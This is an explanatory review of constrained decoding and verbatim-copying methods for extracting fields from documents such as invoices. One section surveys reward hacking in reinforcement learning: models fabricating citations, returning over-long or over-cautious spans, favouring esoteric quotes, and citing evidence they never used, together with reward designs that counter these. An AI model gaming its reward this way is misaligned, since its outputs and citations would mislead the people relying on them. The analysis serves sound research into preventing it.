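Other methods sample from the conditioned distribution, exactly or approximately. The simplest is rejection sampling, in which the model generates outputs without the constraint and the software discards invalid ones until a valid one appears. This samples from the distribution exactly but takes 1/Z attempts on average. In the date example, Z is about 0.041, so it would take about 24 attempts. The total would take about 26, and the result would still be "240" or another wrong amount.

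Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removes, and uses that record to adjust later attempts. Suppose the first attempt at the date ends in "2026". The record shows that only 0.1 percent of the probability after those four digits led to a valid output, so ASAp lowers the weight of starting with "2" from 0.96 to 0.00096. The second attempt then starts with "3" in 97.7 percent of cases.

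Real grammars have many more branches than this. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks, and on some the distribution had barely improved by the end. Getting closer to the model's own distribution didn't always give better answers. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples compared with 12 for masking, but on another it produced 69 compared with 363 for masking.

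Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, moved the learning to an earlier stage. For each grammar, they collected 1,000 unconstrained outputs and trained a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the candidate token, whether the output would be valid. During generation, this estimate of c adjusts the scores of the allowed tokens. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the results were four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than those of masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp. However, the method is poorly suited to copying because the constraint differs for every document, and training a correction for each invoice would take far more computation than scoring its spans.

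Sequential Monte Carlo sampling needs no training. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models at a cost similar to that of beam search. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, the software maintains several partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three steps:

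1. It extends each particle by one token under the mask.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by α, the feasible mass at that step.
3. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so promising particles multiply and others disappear.

When the mask removes the hyphen, a particle whose text so far is "2026" loses almost all its weight, and one whose text is "3 March" replaces it. This can happen only if at least one particle started with "3". If each of ten particles has a 4 percent chance of starting that way, about two runs in three would have none.

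Loula and colleagues used ten particles in most of their tests and found only modest gains from correcting the weights. On a benchmark of database queries, accuracy was 55.9 percent with masking alone and 59.7 percent with corrected weights. On a task of stating an agent's goal in a formal language, the correction changed the score from 8.6 to 8.3 percent, which was not a significant difference. Checking the content helped much more on this task than making the distribution faithful. Adding a simulation that tested whether the stated goal fitted a known plan, and resampling along the way, raised the score from 8.3 to 41.9 percent.

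Better guesses about the rest of the output reduce the number of particles needed. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a hidden Markov model, an older and much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. For this simpler model, the probability of a valid ending can be calculated exactly. Masking with a single particle was correct on 66.4 percent of 1,000 function-calling tasks. Sixteen particles raised this to 69.7 percent, and the best version with the hidden Markov model reached 71.6 percent. That version took 10.2 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for masking.

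Unlike Özgü and colleagues' correction, the hidden Markov model doesn't depend on the constraint, so a system could in principle combine it with a new automaton for each document. But the computation grows with the square of the number of arrows in the automaton, so long documents would need a lot of it. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra computation into training the language model itself. It generates outputs with the mask on and uses reinforcement learning to reward good complete outputs, so the model learns to avoid beginnings that lead to bad ones.

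The sampling methods make sense for programs and queries, where nobody can list the valid outputs. Most extraction fields pose an easier problem, since the system usually needs one best answer from a short list. For that, it is much simpler to prompt for the printed form and use a small beam search.

### Null and the probability that the mask removes

If the invoice doesn't print a total, the only correct output from a system limited to copying is null. Allowing null isn't enough, because the model has to choose it before the mask has removed any alternatives. A model that has worked out the total will probably give null a low probability. If that probability is 2 percent, it stays at 2 percent under the mask, and the other 98 percent goes to wrong spans. Conditioning on the whole output being allowed would raise null to about 34 percent, since it would remove most of the alternatives. A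 field description that asks for null unless the invoice prints a total would probably help more.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured what happens to abstention when a mask still allows it. Three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters had to choose one of ten software tools for a request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The prompt explained the "None" option. The tests were in English and Korean.

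Compared with free generation, constrained decoding lowered the share of correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points, and clearly raised it in none. With answers limited to one line in both conditions, adding the mask had these effects on the smallest model in English:

| Correct answers (%) | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
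| Requests with no suitable tool | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| Requests with a suitable tool | 16.5 | 43.0 |

In Korean, the mask raised the same model's correct abstentions from 44.0 to 63.5 percent, mostly because many of its answers without the mask had been unreadable.

The drop in English doesn't contradict the proof that a mask can't hurt an allowed answer, because the proof is about one exact string, while Lee's scoring accepted any answer that contained "None" before the name of a tool. If a model would have written some other words before declining, the mask blocks those words, and the model may output a tool name instead. An extraction model that tends to write "not stated" instead of null could fail in the same way.

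The software can use the mask to detect such conflicts. It already adds up the allowed probabilities, so it can record α at every step with almost no extra computation. For the total, α would be 1, 1 and 0.002, and the 0.002 shows that the model was about to write something else. The system could then discard the extracted total and return null, or send the invoice to a person. It has to check α for every token, since the first two give no sign of trouble.

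Lee found no relation between the probability removed at the first token and the loss in accuracy until that probability reached about 0.48 (uncertainty range 0.32 to 0.52). Above that, the relation was strong. This threshold comes from small models choosing among tool names, so a developer would have to use labelled documents to find a new one.

A low α can also be a false alarm. When a document has unusual spacing, as in "Saint - Gaudens", the mask removes a lot of probability even though the copied name is right. Other errors produce no warning. For example, if the model confidently mistakes the travel price for the total, it writes "240" without interference from the mask.

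### Softer ways to copy

Before logit masks were common, researchers encouraged copying by building it into the network. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CopyGen, trace this line of work to CopyNet in 2016 and the pointer-generator networks that See, Liu and Manning introduced for summaries in 2017. A pointer-generator network mixes two distributions at every step, one over its vocabulary and one over the words of the source:

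P(w) = g × P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) × Σ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention on source position i, the sum runs over the positions where the word w occurs, and g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between generating and copying. The network can copy a rare name that isn't in its vocabulary and still generate words that aren't in the source.

A model with a high probability of copying can still output a word that isn't in the source. Suppose g, the probability of generating from the vocabulary, is 0.1 when the network fills in the purchase order number, and the vocabulary distribution gives "PO" 40 percent. "PO" then has a probability of 4 percent, although it appears nowhere on the invoice. The function that normally produces g approaches zero but never reaches it.

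Even if g were exactly zero, only the individual words would have to come from the source. The network could copy "30" from the payment terms and "March 2026" from the first line, and return "30 March 2026", a plausible due date that the invoice doesn't contain. The sum over positions also merges the two occurrences of "Brno".

CopySpan, a 2021 method that copies whole spans at once, avoids such mixtures within a span. Zhang and colleagues trained a version on top of three language models whose own weights stayed fixed. It averaged 32.1 percent exact match on their benchmark, compared with 51.9 percent for the language models alone.

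CopyGen, which reached 70.3 percent, makes three separate decisions. Once enough of the latest output matches the source, a small trained layer uses the length of the match and the model's internal state to decide whether to start copying. A second layer predicts how far to copy. The decision to stop depends on the margin by which the next source token leads the strongest alternative.

CopyGen's proposals are deliberately long, mainly for speed. On scientific articles with Qwen3-8B, the median proposal was 197 tokens long and the median accepted part was 140. Across the three models, CopyGen produced about 901 tokens per second with long proposals, compared with 59 without them.

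CopyGen's accuracy gain comes almost entirely from the learned adjustment of the margin. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 77.0 to 60.5 percent, about the same as without CopyGen. A fixed rule can't replace the learned adjustment because errors inside a passage need a higher margin, errors past its end need a lower one, and the raw margins for the two kinds of error overlap. Adding 1 to every margin raised the average on the three realistic tasks from 58.0 to 59.5 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for the learned version.

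The adjustment doesn't always carry over to new kinds of documents. When trained only on articles and code, the adjustment left Qwen3-8B's score on contracts at 16.3 percent, the same as without CopyGen. With training on contracts, the score was 34.8 percent.

CopyGen disturbs the model's other choices much less than a hard mask does. Zhang and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities with and without CopyGen at the point where a copied passage should end, and found them nearly identical. But CopyGen doesn't guarantee that the output stays within the source text, because the model can still depart from it whenever a rival token has a large enough lead.

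This freedom helps with the invoice's total. After "20", the next source token, "2", has a margin of about −6.9 against "4", so a small adjustment would be unlikely to change the outcome, and the model would write 2040. The same freedom lets it write "PO-0417" in the purchase order field.

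## What a verbatim guarantee does not cover

A copying constraint keeps "PO-0417" out of the invoice's record because the string isn't in the document, but even a perfectly implemented constraint allows the many wrong values that do appear there.

### Real text, wrong answer

The simplest failure is a selection error, such as returning the travel price, "240", as the invoice's total. The human ratings of GopherCite, DeepMind's quoting system, show how much depends on choosing the right text. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply, and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. For comparison, they paired the correct answers to 115 factual questions with different pieces of text from the right Wikipedia article:

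| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Plausible and supported (percent) |
|---|---|
| a random sentence | 3.5 |
| the article's first sentence | 19.1 |
| the sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3 |
| the passage a human annotator chose | 83.5 |

All of this evidence was verbatim and the answers were the same, so the differences come from the choice of text.

GopherCite's own answers and quotes reached 80 percent on these questions, give or take about 6 points. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, its best version reached 67 percent, while the original language model, with only a few examples in its prompt and the copying mask, reached 21 percent. The original model already quoted verbatim, so the gain came from better answers and better-chosen quotes. Much of it came from using a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to pick the best of many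 drafts. When GopherCite also declined to answer the 30 percent of questions with the lowest scores, its ratings rose to about 90 percent on the first set and 80 percent on the second.

A span can also be partly wrong. Constrained tagging tends to close its tags too late. About a third of the text that ACL-Verbatim's tagger returned wasn't evidence, although all of it came from the papers.

### Text cut off from its context

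Suppose the invoice also contained the sentence "This invoice does not replace invoice 0398". A system with a field for the replaced invoice might return "0398", which appears in the text but is wrong because of the "not". A system can also drop a condition. From "2% discount if paid within 10 days", it might return only "2%", and the accounting software would then deduct 2% from a late payment.

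Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured a related problem in summaries that consist entirely of copied text. They ran 16 summarisation systems on 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and two people checked each of the 1,600 summaries for five types of error:

| Error | What goes wrong | Summaries (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | a word such as "that" or "they" refers to something else than in the article | 3.9 |
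| Incomplete coreference | such a word has no clear referent | 15.4 |
| Incorrect discourse | a linking word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour | 1.1 |
| Incomplete discourse | a linking word or fragment lacks the neighbour it needs | 10.7 |
| Other misleading information | the selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9 |

In one summary, the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" came directly before "to clean up the trash". In the article, the climbers died trying to reach the top of Mount Everest.

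At least one error occurred in 484 summaries, or 30.3 percent. Only the two "incorrect" types of error produce claims the article doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5 percent of summaries. The other types make the summary unclear or slanted. An earlier study that the paper cites found unsupported content in about 30 percent of freely written summaries of such articles, so copying seems to prevent most of the serious errors.

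Problems varied with the size of the extracted pieces. The system that took the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, while the one that joined sentence fragments had the most cases of incorrect discourse. Field values are usually shorter than sentences or fragments, and a value cut from the middle of a sentence can lose a "not" that the whole sentence would keep. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often such errors would occur on invoices.

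The simplest countermeasure is to store the whole sentence with each value, so that the condition is available to a reviewer or a later check. GopherCite's reward model received the quote without the rest of the document, so it couldn't detect whether the next sentence retracted the claim. Such errors are hard to detect automatically. Zhang and colleagues' detector for incorrect coreference was right in 28 of the 32 cases it flagged, but it missed more than half of the cases that people had found.

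### When the source is wrong

GopherCite's developers warn that a supported claim can still be false. They tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters judged 59.3 percent of its TruthfulQA answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent true and informative.

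Menick and colleagues argue that the format encourages such answers. Hardly any web page bothers to state that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a true answer has nothing to quote. The original model, without quotes, gave true and informative answers 21.2 percent of the time, so quoting barely changed the result. (TruthfulQA's questions are adversarial, and the gap between supported and true is probably smaller on ordinary ones.)

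In invoice processing, the task is usually to record what the document states, so the system has to assume the source is correct, as Wang and Wu note. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice that lists their own bank account, the system will extract the account number correctly and the company will pay the fraudster. To catch the fraud, the company has to compare the account with its own supplier records.

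### A damaged text layer

A verbatim guarantee applies to the string the software receives. For a scanned invoice, that string comes from optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of a page into text. If the OCR program misreads the zero in "0417" as a capital letter O, the text contains "O417", and the copying mask allows this string and blocks the correct one. A model that writes freely might correct the error, especially if it can also see the image, but it might also change a number that was right.

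Longer values are more likely to contain a misread character. If the program misreads one character in 100, independently of the others, it damages a four-character invoice number about 4 percent of the time and a 24-character Czech bank account number about 21 percent of the time. On real scans, errors tend to cluster on the bad pages, so the same average error rate would damage fewer values.

PDF files that come straight from accounting software need no OCR, but converting them to text can still introduce errors. A PDF mainly records which shapes to draw at which positions, so conversion software has to work out the characters, spaces and reading order. For example, an invoice might have two columns, with "Bill to" above "Brno" on the left and "Ship to" above "Prague" on the right. Software that reads row by row produces "Bill to Ship to Brno Prague", which contains the phrase "Ship to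 Brno", found nowhere on the page. A system could then copy "Brno" as the shipping city, and the surrounding text would appear to support it. A PDF can also contain text that a model can copy but a reader can't see, such as white letters on a white background.

The choice of conversion program can be decisive, as it was in Wang and Shen's tests on document images.

The software has to correct OCR errors before it builds the constraint. If it changes "O417" to "0417" in the source text, the mask will allow the right value. Comparing the output of two OCR programs can reveal doubtful characters. International bank account numbers include check digits that reveal any single misread digit, but most invoice numbers have none. For these, the software can keep the page coordinates of each character and show a reviewer the original image next to the value.

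### Joining short pieces

Some values may be split across a document, such as a company name that continues on the next page after a footer. A designer might therefore let the system join several spans into one value, but this weakens the guarantee. The system can now take "20" from "2026" and "40" from "€240" and return 2040, the invoice's correct total. But the pieces have nothing to do with the calculation, and the same rule would allow 4020, or "Prague" assembled from "P", "ra", "g" and "ue".

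If the system can join copied pieces as short as one character, it can produce any string made from characters in the document. The invoice contains every digit except 8 and 9, so the system can produce 4,096 of the 10,000 possible four-digit strings. Without joining, it can produce only "0417" and "2026". With joining, it can also produce "P0417", and only the lack of a capital O and a hyphen in the invoice prevents it from producing "PO-0417".

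A minimum piece length restores part of the guarantee. Let L be the minimum and n the length of the value, both in characters. The value can then have at most n/L pieces, rounded down, which leaves three cases:

- If n < L, the system can't return the value at all.
- If L ≤ n < 2L, there is room for only one piece, so the value must be an ordinary span.
- If n ≥ 2L, the value may combine pieces from different places.

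On the invoice, each increase in the minimum blocks some invented values and some real ones:

| Minimum length | A joined value that still gets through | Real text that no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Prague" | none |
| 2 | "2040" | "3", the day of the month |
| 3 | "30 March 2026" | "12", the number of hours |
| 4 | "Travel: €150" | "240" |
| 5 | "Travel: €150" | "0417" and "Brno" |

The designer can avoid the losses in the last column by accepting a single span of any length and applying the minimum only to joined values. The false combinations remain, and longer documents have more of them. In a two-piece value of length n, the seam can be in n − 2L + 1 places. For each place, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the document's length, up to about 16,000 for the invoice and 100 million for a contract of 10,000 characters.

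A stricter test checks overlapping windows instead of separate pieces. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory and measured the share of all 25-character windows in an answer that occur in the source. If a system requires every window to occur in the source, that includes the windows that span a join between two pieces. With windows of three characters, "30 March 2026" fails at "0 M". "Travel: €150" passes, because both prices on the invoice follow a space and a euro sign, so the text can switch from one to the other. With windows of four characters, it fails at ": €1". In general, with windows of L characters, a join passes only where the two places in the source share L − 1 characters.

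Windows of 25 characters suit long answers but would be useless for this invoice, where no field value is that long. For short fields, returning a list of spans with their offsets is safer than returning one joined string, because a reviewer can then see that "2040" came from a year and a travel price.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Training can make occasional errors more frequent. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A score that only checks whether each value occurs in the source is easy to compute, but a model can raise it without extracting the right values, which researchers call reward hacking.

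It is hard to prove that a reward caused a particular behaviour. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at different stages of training. Models trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences fabricated citations at a rate of 56.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for base models without that training. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the instruction-trained models but not in the base models overall. A simple scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations gave the instruction-trained models' answers the higher score 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since instruction-following alone could explain the results and the study didn't change any reward during training.

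Other studies changed the reward. In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract events from text, and details such as who attacked whom and where. They trained the baseline with rewards for accuracy and a readable output format. Adding a reward for spans that occur verbatim in the source raised the average F1 from 27.4 to 28.7, but the model also missed 2,422 more details than the baseline. The researchers call this "over-conservative extraction".

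The likely reason is the reward's formula, which averages over the spans the model returns and gives zero to an output with no spans. Suppose a model is certain that three details are verbatim and gives a fourth a probability p of being verbatim. Returning all four earns (3 + p)/4 on average, while leaving out the doubtful one earns 1. The zero for empty outputs discourages the model from returning nothing, but one safe value is enough to earn the full score. If null counted as a success, the model could earn the full score by returning null for every field.

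Adjali and colleagues countered this with a coverage reward, which compares the number of returned details with the number in the reference answer. Coverage alone would reward the model for filling the gaps with arbitrary real text, so they also penalised excess values and kept the accuracy reward. With all six rewards, the increase in missing details fell to 956 and F1 reached 30.8. The reward was observed to make the model more cautious, but accuracy also improved, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking.

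Over-long spans are another obvious exploit. The whole invoice is a substring of itself, so a model could return all 127 characters for every field and pass an occurrence check. It would even pass a check that the output contains the right invoice number. EAGER includes a reward against this. If the returned span contains the correct one, its score is

max(0, shared words / all words − extra words / correct words).

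Extracting "Ship to Brno" instead of "Brno" gives 1/3 − 2, which is negative, so the score is 0. Boundary errors were rare in EAGER with or without this reward.

*SelfCite* (2025) guards against a similar problem in citations. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and first adds or removes citations in the worse one until both cite the same number of sentences. Otherwise the model could learn to cite more. The paper reports that this balancing clearly improved citation quality. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) documents the tendency to return too much in a neighbouring task, naming the emotions in a video. The model learned to list many emotion words because each extra word raised its chance of matching the reference answer. The paper addressed this by lowering the reward as the list grew longer than the reference.

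A model could also favour frequent strings. "2026" appears on almost every invoice from that year, so it would nearly always pass an occurrence check for any field. This risk is inferred from the definition of the reward, and none of these training studies reports a model doing it. Rewarding the correct position prevents it. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) scores evidence by the F1 overlap between its source intervals and the correct ones. If the correct answer is the "Brno" in the shipping address, the "Brno" in the billing address scores zero. The whole invoice scores only about 0.06 if overlap is counted in characters, so this also discourages over-long spans.

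Rewards can push towards rare strings as well. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, rewarded quotes that a second, fixed model could predict much better with the document than without it. If ℓ is that model's average prediction error per token, the initial reward was

ℓ(quote) − ℓ(quote, given the document and question).

Suppose the document reduces the error from 4 to 0.4 for an ordinary phrase and from 9 to 0.9 for an obscure reference code. The reward is the reduction in error, so the phrase gets a reward of 3.6 and the code gets 8.1, whether or not the code is relevant. The paper reports that the model tended to exploit this with wordy or esoteric quotes, though its main evidence is lower accuracy rather than a count of such quotes. Dividing the reward by the error without the document gives both quotes 0.9. This change raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a long-document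 test from 32.4 to 36.2 percent.

With the corrected reward, an irrelevant but real quote would probably still score well, because any text in the document becomes easier to predict once the second model can see the document. For example, "Travel: €240" could earn a reward when the question is about the shipping city. LongR has to counteract this with a separate reward for the correct answer.

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, observed a related failure directly. They rewarded models both for correct answers and for repeating key evidence in their reasoning. The table shows the results for a 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is averaged over four benchmarks, and the other columns come from one of them. Copying is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt.

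| Reward | Accuracy (percent) | Copying (percent) | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct answers only | 80.2 | 35.7 | 2,808 |
| plus repeating key evidence | 78.5 | 36.6 | 5,727 |
| plus a penalty for copying irrelevant text | 82.3 | 27.0 | 2,066 |

The evidence reward barely changed the share of copied text, but the reasoning became twice as long, so the amount of copied text also roughly doubled. A smaller model lost 8.3 points of accuracy on longer inputs. The penalty for copying irrelevant text solved the problem, but only when combined with the evidence reward. On its own, the penalty also discouraged useful copying and lowered accuracy. Both the reward and the penalty require training data that marks the relevant passages.

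A model can also cite a relevant passage without using it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents that search for documents and then reason as if they hadn't read them. The paper's training method rewards an agent for citing the identifiers of documents that the search returned. An agent could earn this reward by citing any of them, so the method also damages the cited evidence and checks whether the agent becomes less likely to call it helpful. Another reward compares the final answer with the evidence.

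A developer could run a similar test on an extraction system by changing "0417" to "0932" throughout the invoice. If the system still returns "0417", the number didn't come from the document. A copying mask would make that result impossible, but the test can still check whether the system selects the right text. If the developer changes only the city after "Ship to" and the system still returns "Brno", it has been taking the city from the billing address.

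## Values the document does not state word for word

Four of the invoice's seven fields have values that do not appear word for word in the document, so a system that can only copy gets all four wrong, no matter how well it chooses spans.

### The coverage ceiling

Consider only the fields whose correct value is not null. Let p be the share of them whose correct value occurs verbatim in the document, and a the share of those for which the system returns the right string. On the remaining fields, every span is wrong, and so is null. The accuracy on non-null fields is therefore

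accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × 0 = p × a.

Since a is at most 1, accuracy can't exceed p, however good the model is. Six of the invoice's fields have a value, and only the invoice number and the shipping city occur verbatim, so p is 1/3. A perfect selector therefore gets 33 percent of these six fields right. If it also returns null for the purchase order number, it gets three of all seven fields right, or 43 percent. The other four fields can contain wrong values instead of being empty, since a copying mask can turn a correctly calculated total into "2026".

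The ceiling depends on how the scorer compares values. The benchmark *ExtractBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, converts dates to ISO format before comparing them, so "3 March 2026" would count as correct and p would rise to 1/2. Rewriting the schema to ask for the currency sign instead of the code would raise p to 2/3. Another program still has to do the conversion.

Searching the document for each correct value often overestimates p. Suppose an invoice lists 2 hours of work at €15 an hour, with payment due within 30 days. The total, 30, appears in the text, but only as the number of days. A system that returned that span would be marked correct even though the span is not the total.

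### How many values occur verbatim

The datasets that report this share count rather different things. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) present QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. The people who wrote the questions had read only the title and abstract, so they couldn't fit their questions to the wording of the paper. Other annotators answered from the full text and recorded what kind of answer they gave:

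| Kind of answer | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| extractive, taken from the text | 51.8 |
| abstractive, in the annotator's own words | 24.2 |
| yes or no | 13.9 |
| unanswerable | 10.2 |

Among answerable questions, p is about 58 percent. That figure is too high for a system that returns one span per question, because an extractive answer in QASPER can consist of several separate spans.

The share also depends on the source text. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) had annotators write 46,765 questions and answers about books and films from plot summaries, with software that blocked copying. Of the answers, 44.05 percent occur as spans in the summaries and 29.57 percent in the books and scripts themselves. The share is lower for the full texts even though they are roughly 95 times as long, which gives short answers far more chances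 to match by accident.

Copying suits business fields better. Palm, Laws and Winther (2018), in *Attend, Copy, Parse*, used about 1.2 million invoices from a commercial service whose customers correct its mistakes by typing in the right value. The recorded invoice number appeared in the text of 90 percent of the test invoices. Most of the rest didn't match because the text-recognition software misread characters or because customers typed in values that the invoice didn't contain. So even a field that looks purely verbatim has a p below 1 in a real archive.

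For dates and amounts, the search succeeded in 79 to 84 percent of cases. But the researchers first ran a parser over the strings in the document, so "3 March 2026" would count as a match for "2026-03-03". Those figures are therefore an upper limit for copying followed by conversion, and the limit for copying alone can only be lower.

*VERDICT* (2026) found that 216 of 235 numbers (92 percent) and 320 of 393 compound names (81 percent) extracted from chemistry articles occurred there verbatim. Most of the remaining names were standardised forms or expanded abbreviations. Another 15 of the numbers occurred in the article but belonged in a different field. These counts cover only what a model returned, so they provide little information about values it missed. Only half of the text snippets the model supplied as evidence closely matched the article.

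Clinical records also contain both values that are stated word for word and values that aren't, though these studies measure errors rather than the share of values that appear verbatim. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model that extracted fields from ultrasound reports got 97.3 percent of dates and 92.7 percent of numbers right, and its errors were concentrated in free-text fields and categories. In *Infherno* (2025), the system calculated the date a condition began, which the human annotator had left out, by subtracting six weeks from the visit date.

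Keeping the source wording can make extracted values harder to search. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, keeps the clinicians' terms and abbreviations for diagnoses, so anyone who wants to find all patients with one condition may first have to map the different terms to each other.

### How a benchmark can hide the ceiling

For years, the best-known tests of reading comprehension contained only questions that a span could answer. Annotators for SQuAD, for example, wrote questions while looking at the passage and chose a span as each answer. Kočiský and colleagues objected that this rules out many reasonable questions because no span would contain their answers.

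The *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, by Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), applied the restriction to 18 existing datasets. The organisers wanted to test how well systems cope with unfamiliar kinds of text, and they required every answer to be a span of the passage. They therefore removed whatever didn't fit:

- From DROP, a set of questions about quantities in Wikipedia paragraphs, they kept only the questions with extractive answers and dropped the numeric answers that have to be worked out.
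- From multiple-choice exams, they kept a question only if the correct option occurred in the text.
- From a biomedical dataset, they discarded every abstract that didn't contain the exact answer.
- From two other datasets, they removed questions that had no answer.

This sets p to 1, so the score measures only a. The winning system reached an average F1 of 72.5 on the 12 datasets used for testing. If only half the questions in some original collection had span answers, a system that scored 72.5 on that half would score about 36 on the whole. (The conversion is rough, since F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.)

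The organisers gave sensible reasons for allowing only span answers, which are easier to score consistently and were already used in many popular datasets. They also stated clearly what they had removed. But a developer who picks an extraction method by these scores learns nothing about how it handles fields that need a calculation. The same is true of Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison of models that select spans with models that generate text, because every answer in it was a span.

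### Calculations and rules in long documents

Recent systems are good at copying, so harder tests focus on values that take more than copying. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 systems on 100 synthetic documents with a total of 2,622 pages and about 144,000 values. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, one of the products they rank.

The table shows the three systems that got the most documents completely right. Each cell gives the percentage of documents without errors, followed by the average F1 for individual values.

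| Group | Values per document | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | LlamaExtract, top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation rules | 5,513 | 36.4 / 97.5 | 27.3 / 97.2 | 36.4 / 99.7 |
| Custom terminology | 1,089 | 71.4 / 98.5 | 64.3 / 99.5 | 85.7 / 99.5 |
| Conditional aggregation | 34 | 33.3 / 60.9 | 66.7 / 89.3 | 33.3 / 60.1 |
| Relational diagrams | 117 | 90.0 / 98.2 | 80.0 / 98.0 | 70.0 / 96.0 |
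| Charts and maps | 54 | 80.0 / 97.8 | 64.0 / 94.7 | 72.0 / 95.7 |
| Long single pages | 501 | 14.3 / 92.1 | 57.1 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 92.8 |

Over all groups, Claude Code got 61 documents completely right, Codex 59 and LlamaExtract 56.

The group on interpretation rules has a low share of perfect documents partly because a single mistake among thousands of values makes a document imperfect. Conditional aggregation, which involves sums and counts over items that meet certain conditions, requires only 34 values per document on average but still has the lowest F1 for individual values in the table. Only two of the 18 systems had an F1 above 72 on it.

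In one example, a broadcaster's report requires the number of audience points that count in a given week. The system has to find the programmes that ran that week, cap each programme's points using two rules on another page, add the capped points to get 192, and then add 27 and 35 points from a second table, for a total of 254. One programme has 26 points but may contribute only 20, and missing that cap makes 21 of the document's 35 values wrong.

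Rules can also determine which of several printed values is correct. One document lists shareholdings and later amendments to them, and one company appears in four tables. According to a note on page 2, a restatement replaces the earlier tables, so the correct value is 164,865 from page 32. A system that misses the note may return 181,170 from the original table. A copying constraint cannot prevent this selection error because it allows both numbers, so the system needs the note to choose between them.

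A third kind of rule changes the meaning of words in the document. Under a hotel's booking statement, any booking a company makes for 11 or more clients counts as business, whatever form the company used. One firm used a gift form to book for 30 clients, so the correct category is business, even though the word on the page is "gift".

The benchmark is better evidence of where systems fail than of how often they would fail on ordinary documents. The researchers revised documents until most of their trial systems failed on them, then evaluated some of the same systems. They ran each system only once per document, and the aggregation group has only 12 documents, so one document changes a system's score in that group by about 8 points.

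Zhang and colleagues also asked the systems where the evidence was and, as in *ExtractBench*, gave credit only if both the value and the location were right. By this measure, Codex scored 92.2 on interpretation rules but 33.3 on conditional aggregation, a much larger drop than in its accuracy. The coding agents tended to cite text that appears word for word in the document and leave out evidence for calculated fields. A complete citation for the 254 points would have to include every number and rule used to calculate them.

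### Output heads for sums, counts and yes or no

An early way past the ceiling was to keep the pointing model and give it more ways to answer. The creators of DROP released such a model, NAQANet, with the dataset in 2019. It first predicted the type of answer and then used a matching output head. One head pointed to a span, as before. A second chose a count from 0 to 9. A third did arithmetic by giving every number in the passage a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero:

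result = Σ sᵢ × nᵢ, where each sᵢ is −1, 0 or 1.

If an invoice printed €1,800 for consulting and €240 for travel, this head could assign a plus to both and a zero to everything else, and return 2040. The example invoice prints the hours and the rate instead, and the head can't multiply. None of the 2,187 ways of assigning plus, minus or zero to its seven numbers gives 2040. Without the year, the numbers add up to at most 852. All the numbers except 2026 are multiples of 3, and so is 2040, so no combination that includes the year can equal it. The head also can't produce the due date, because adding 30 to 3 gives 33, not a date in April.

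Training has a problem similar to occurrence ambiguity. If an example gives only the final answer, several calculations may produce that answer, and the example doesn't identify the correct one. On this invoice, 30 − 3 and 417 − 240 − 150 both give 27.

The arithmetic head keeps part of the guarantee, because every operand is a number at a known position in the document and anyone can repeat the sum. The model learns which numbers to include, so it can still choose the wrong ones. The count head keeps less of the guarantee. It could output "2" for the number of charges on the invoice, but the "2" is only a class label and doesn't show which charges were counted. A yes-or-no head, which other question-answering models used, has the same weakness, and its output gives a reader even less to inspect.

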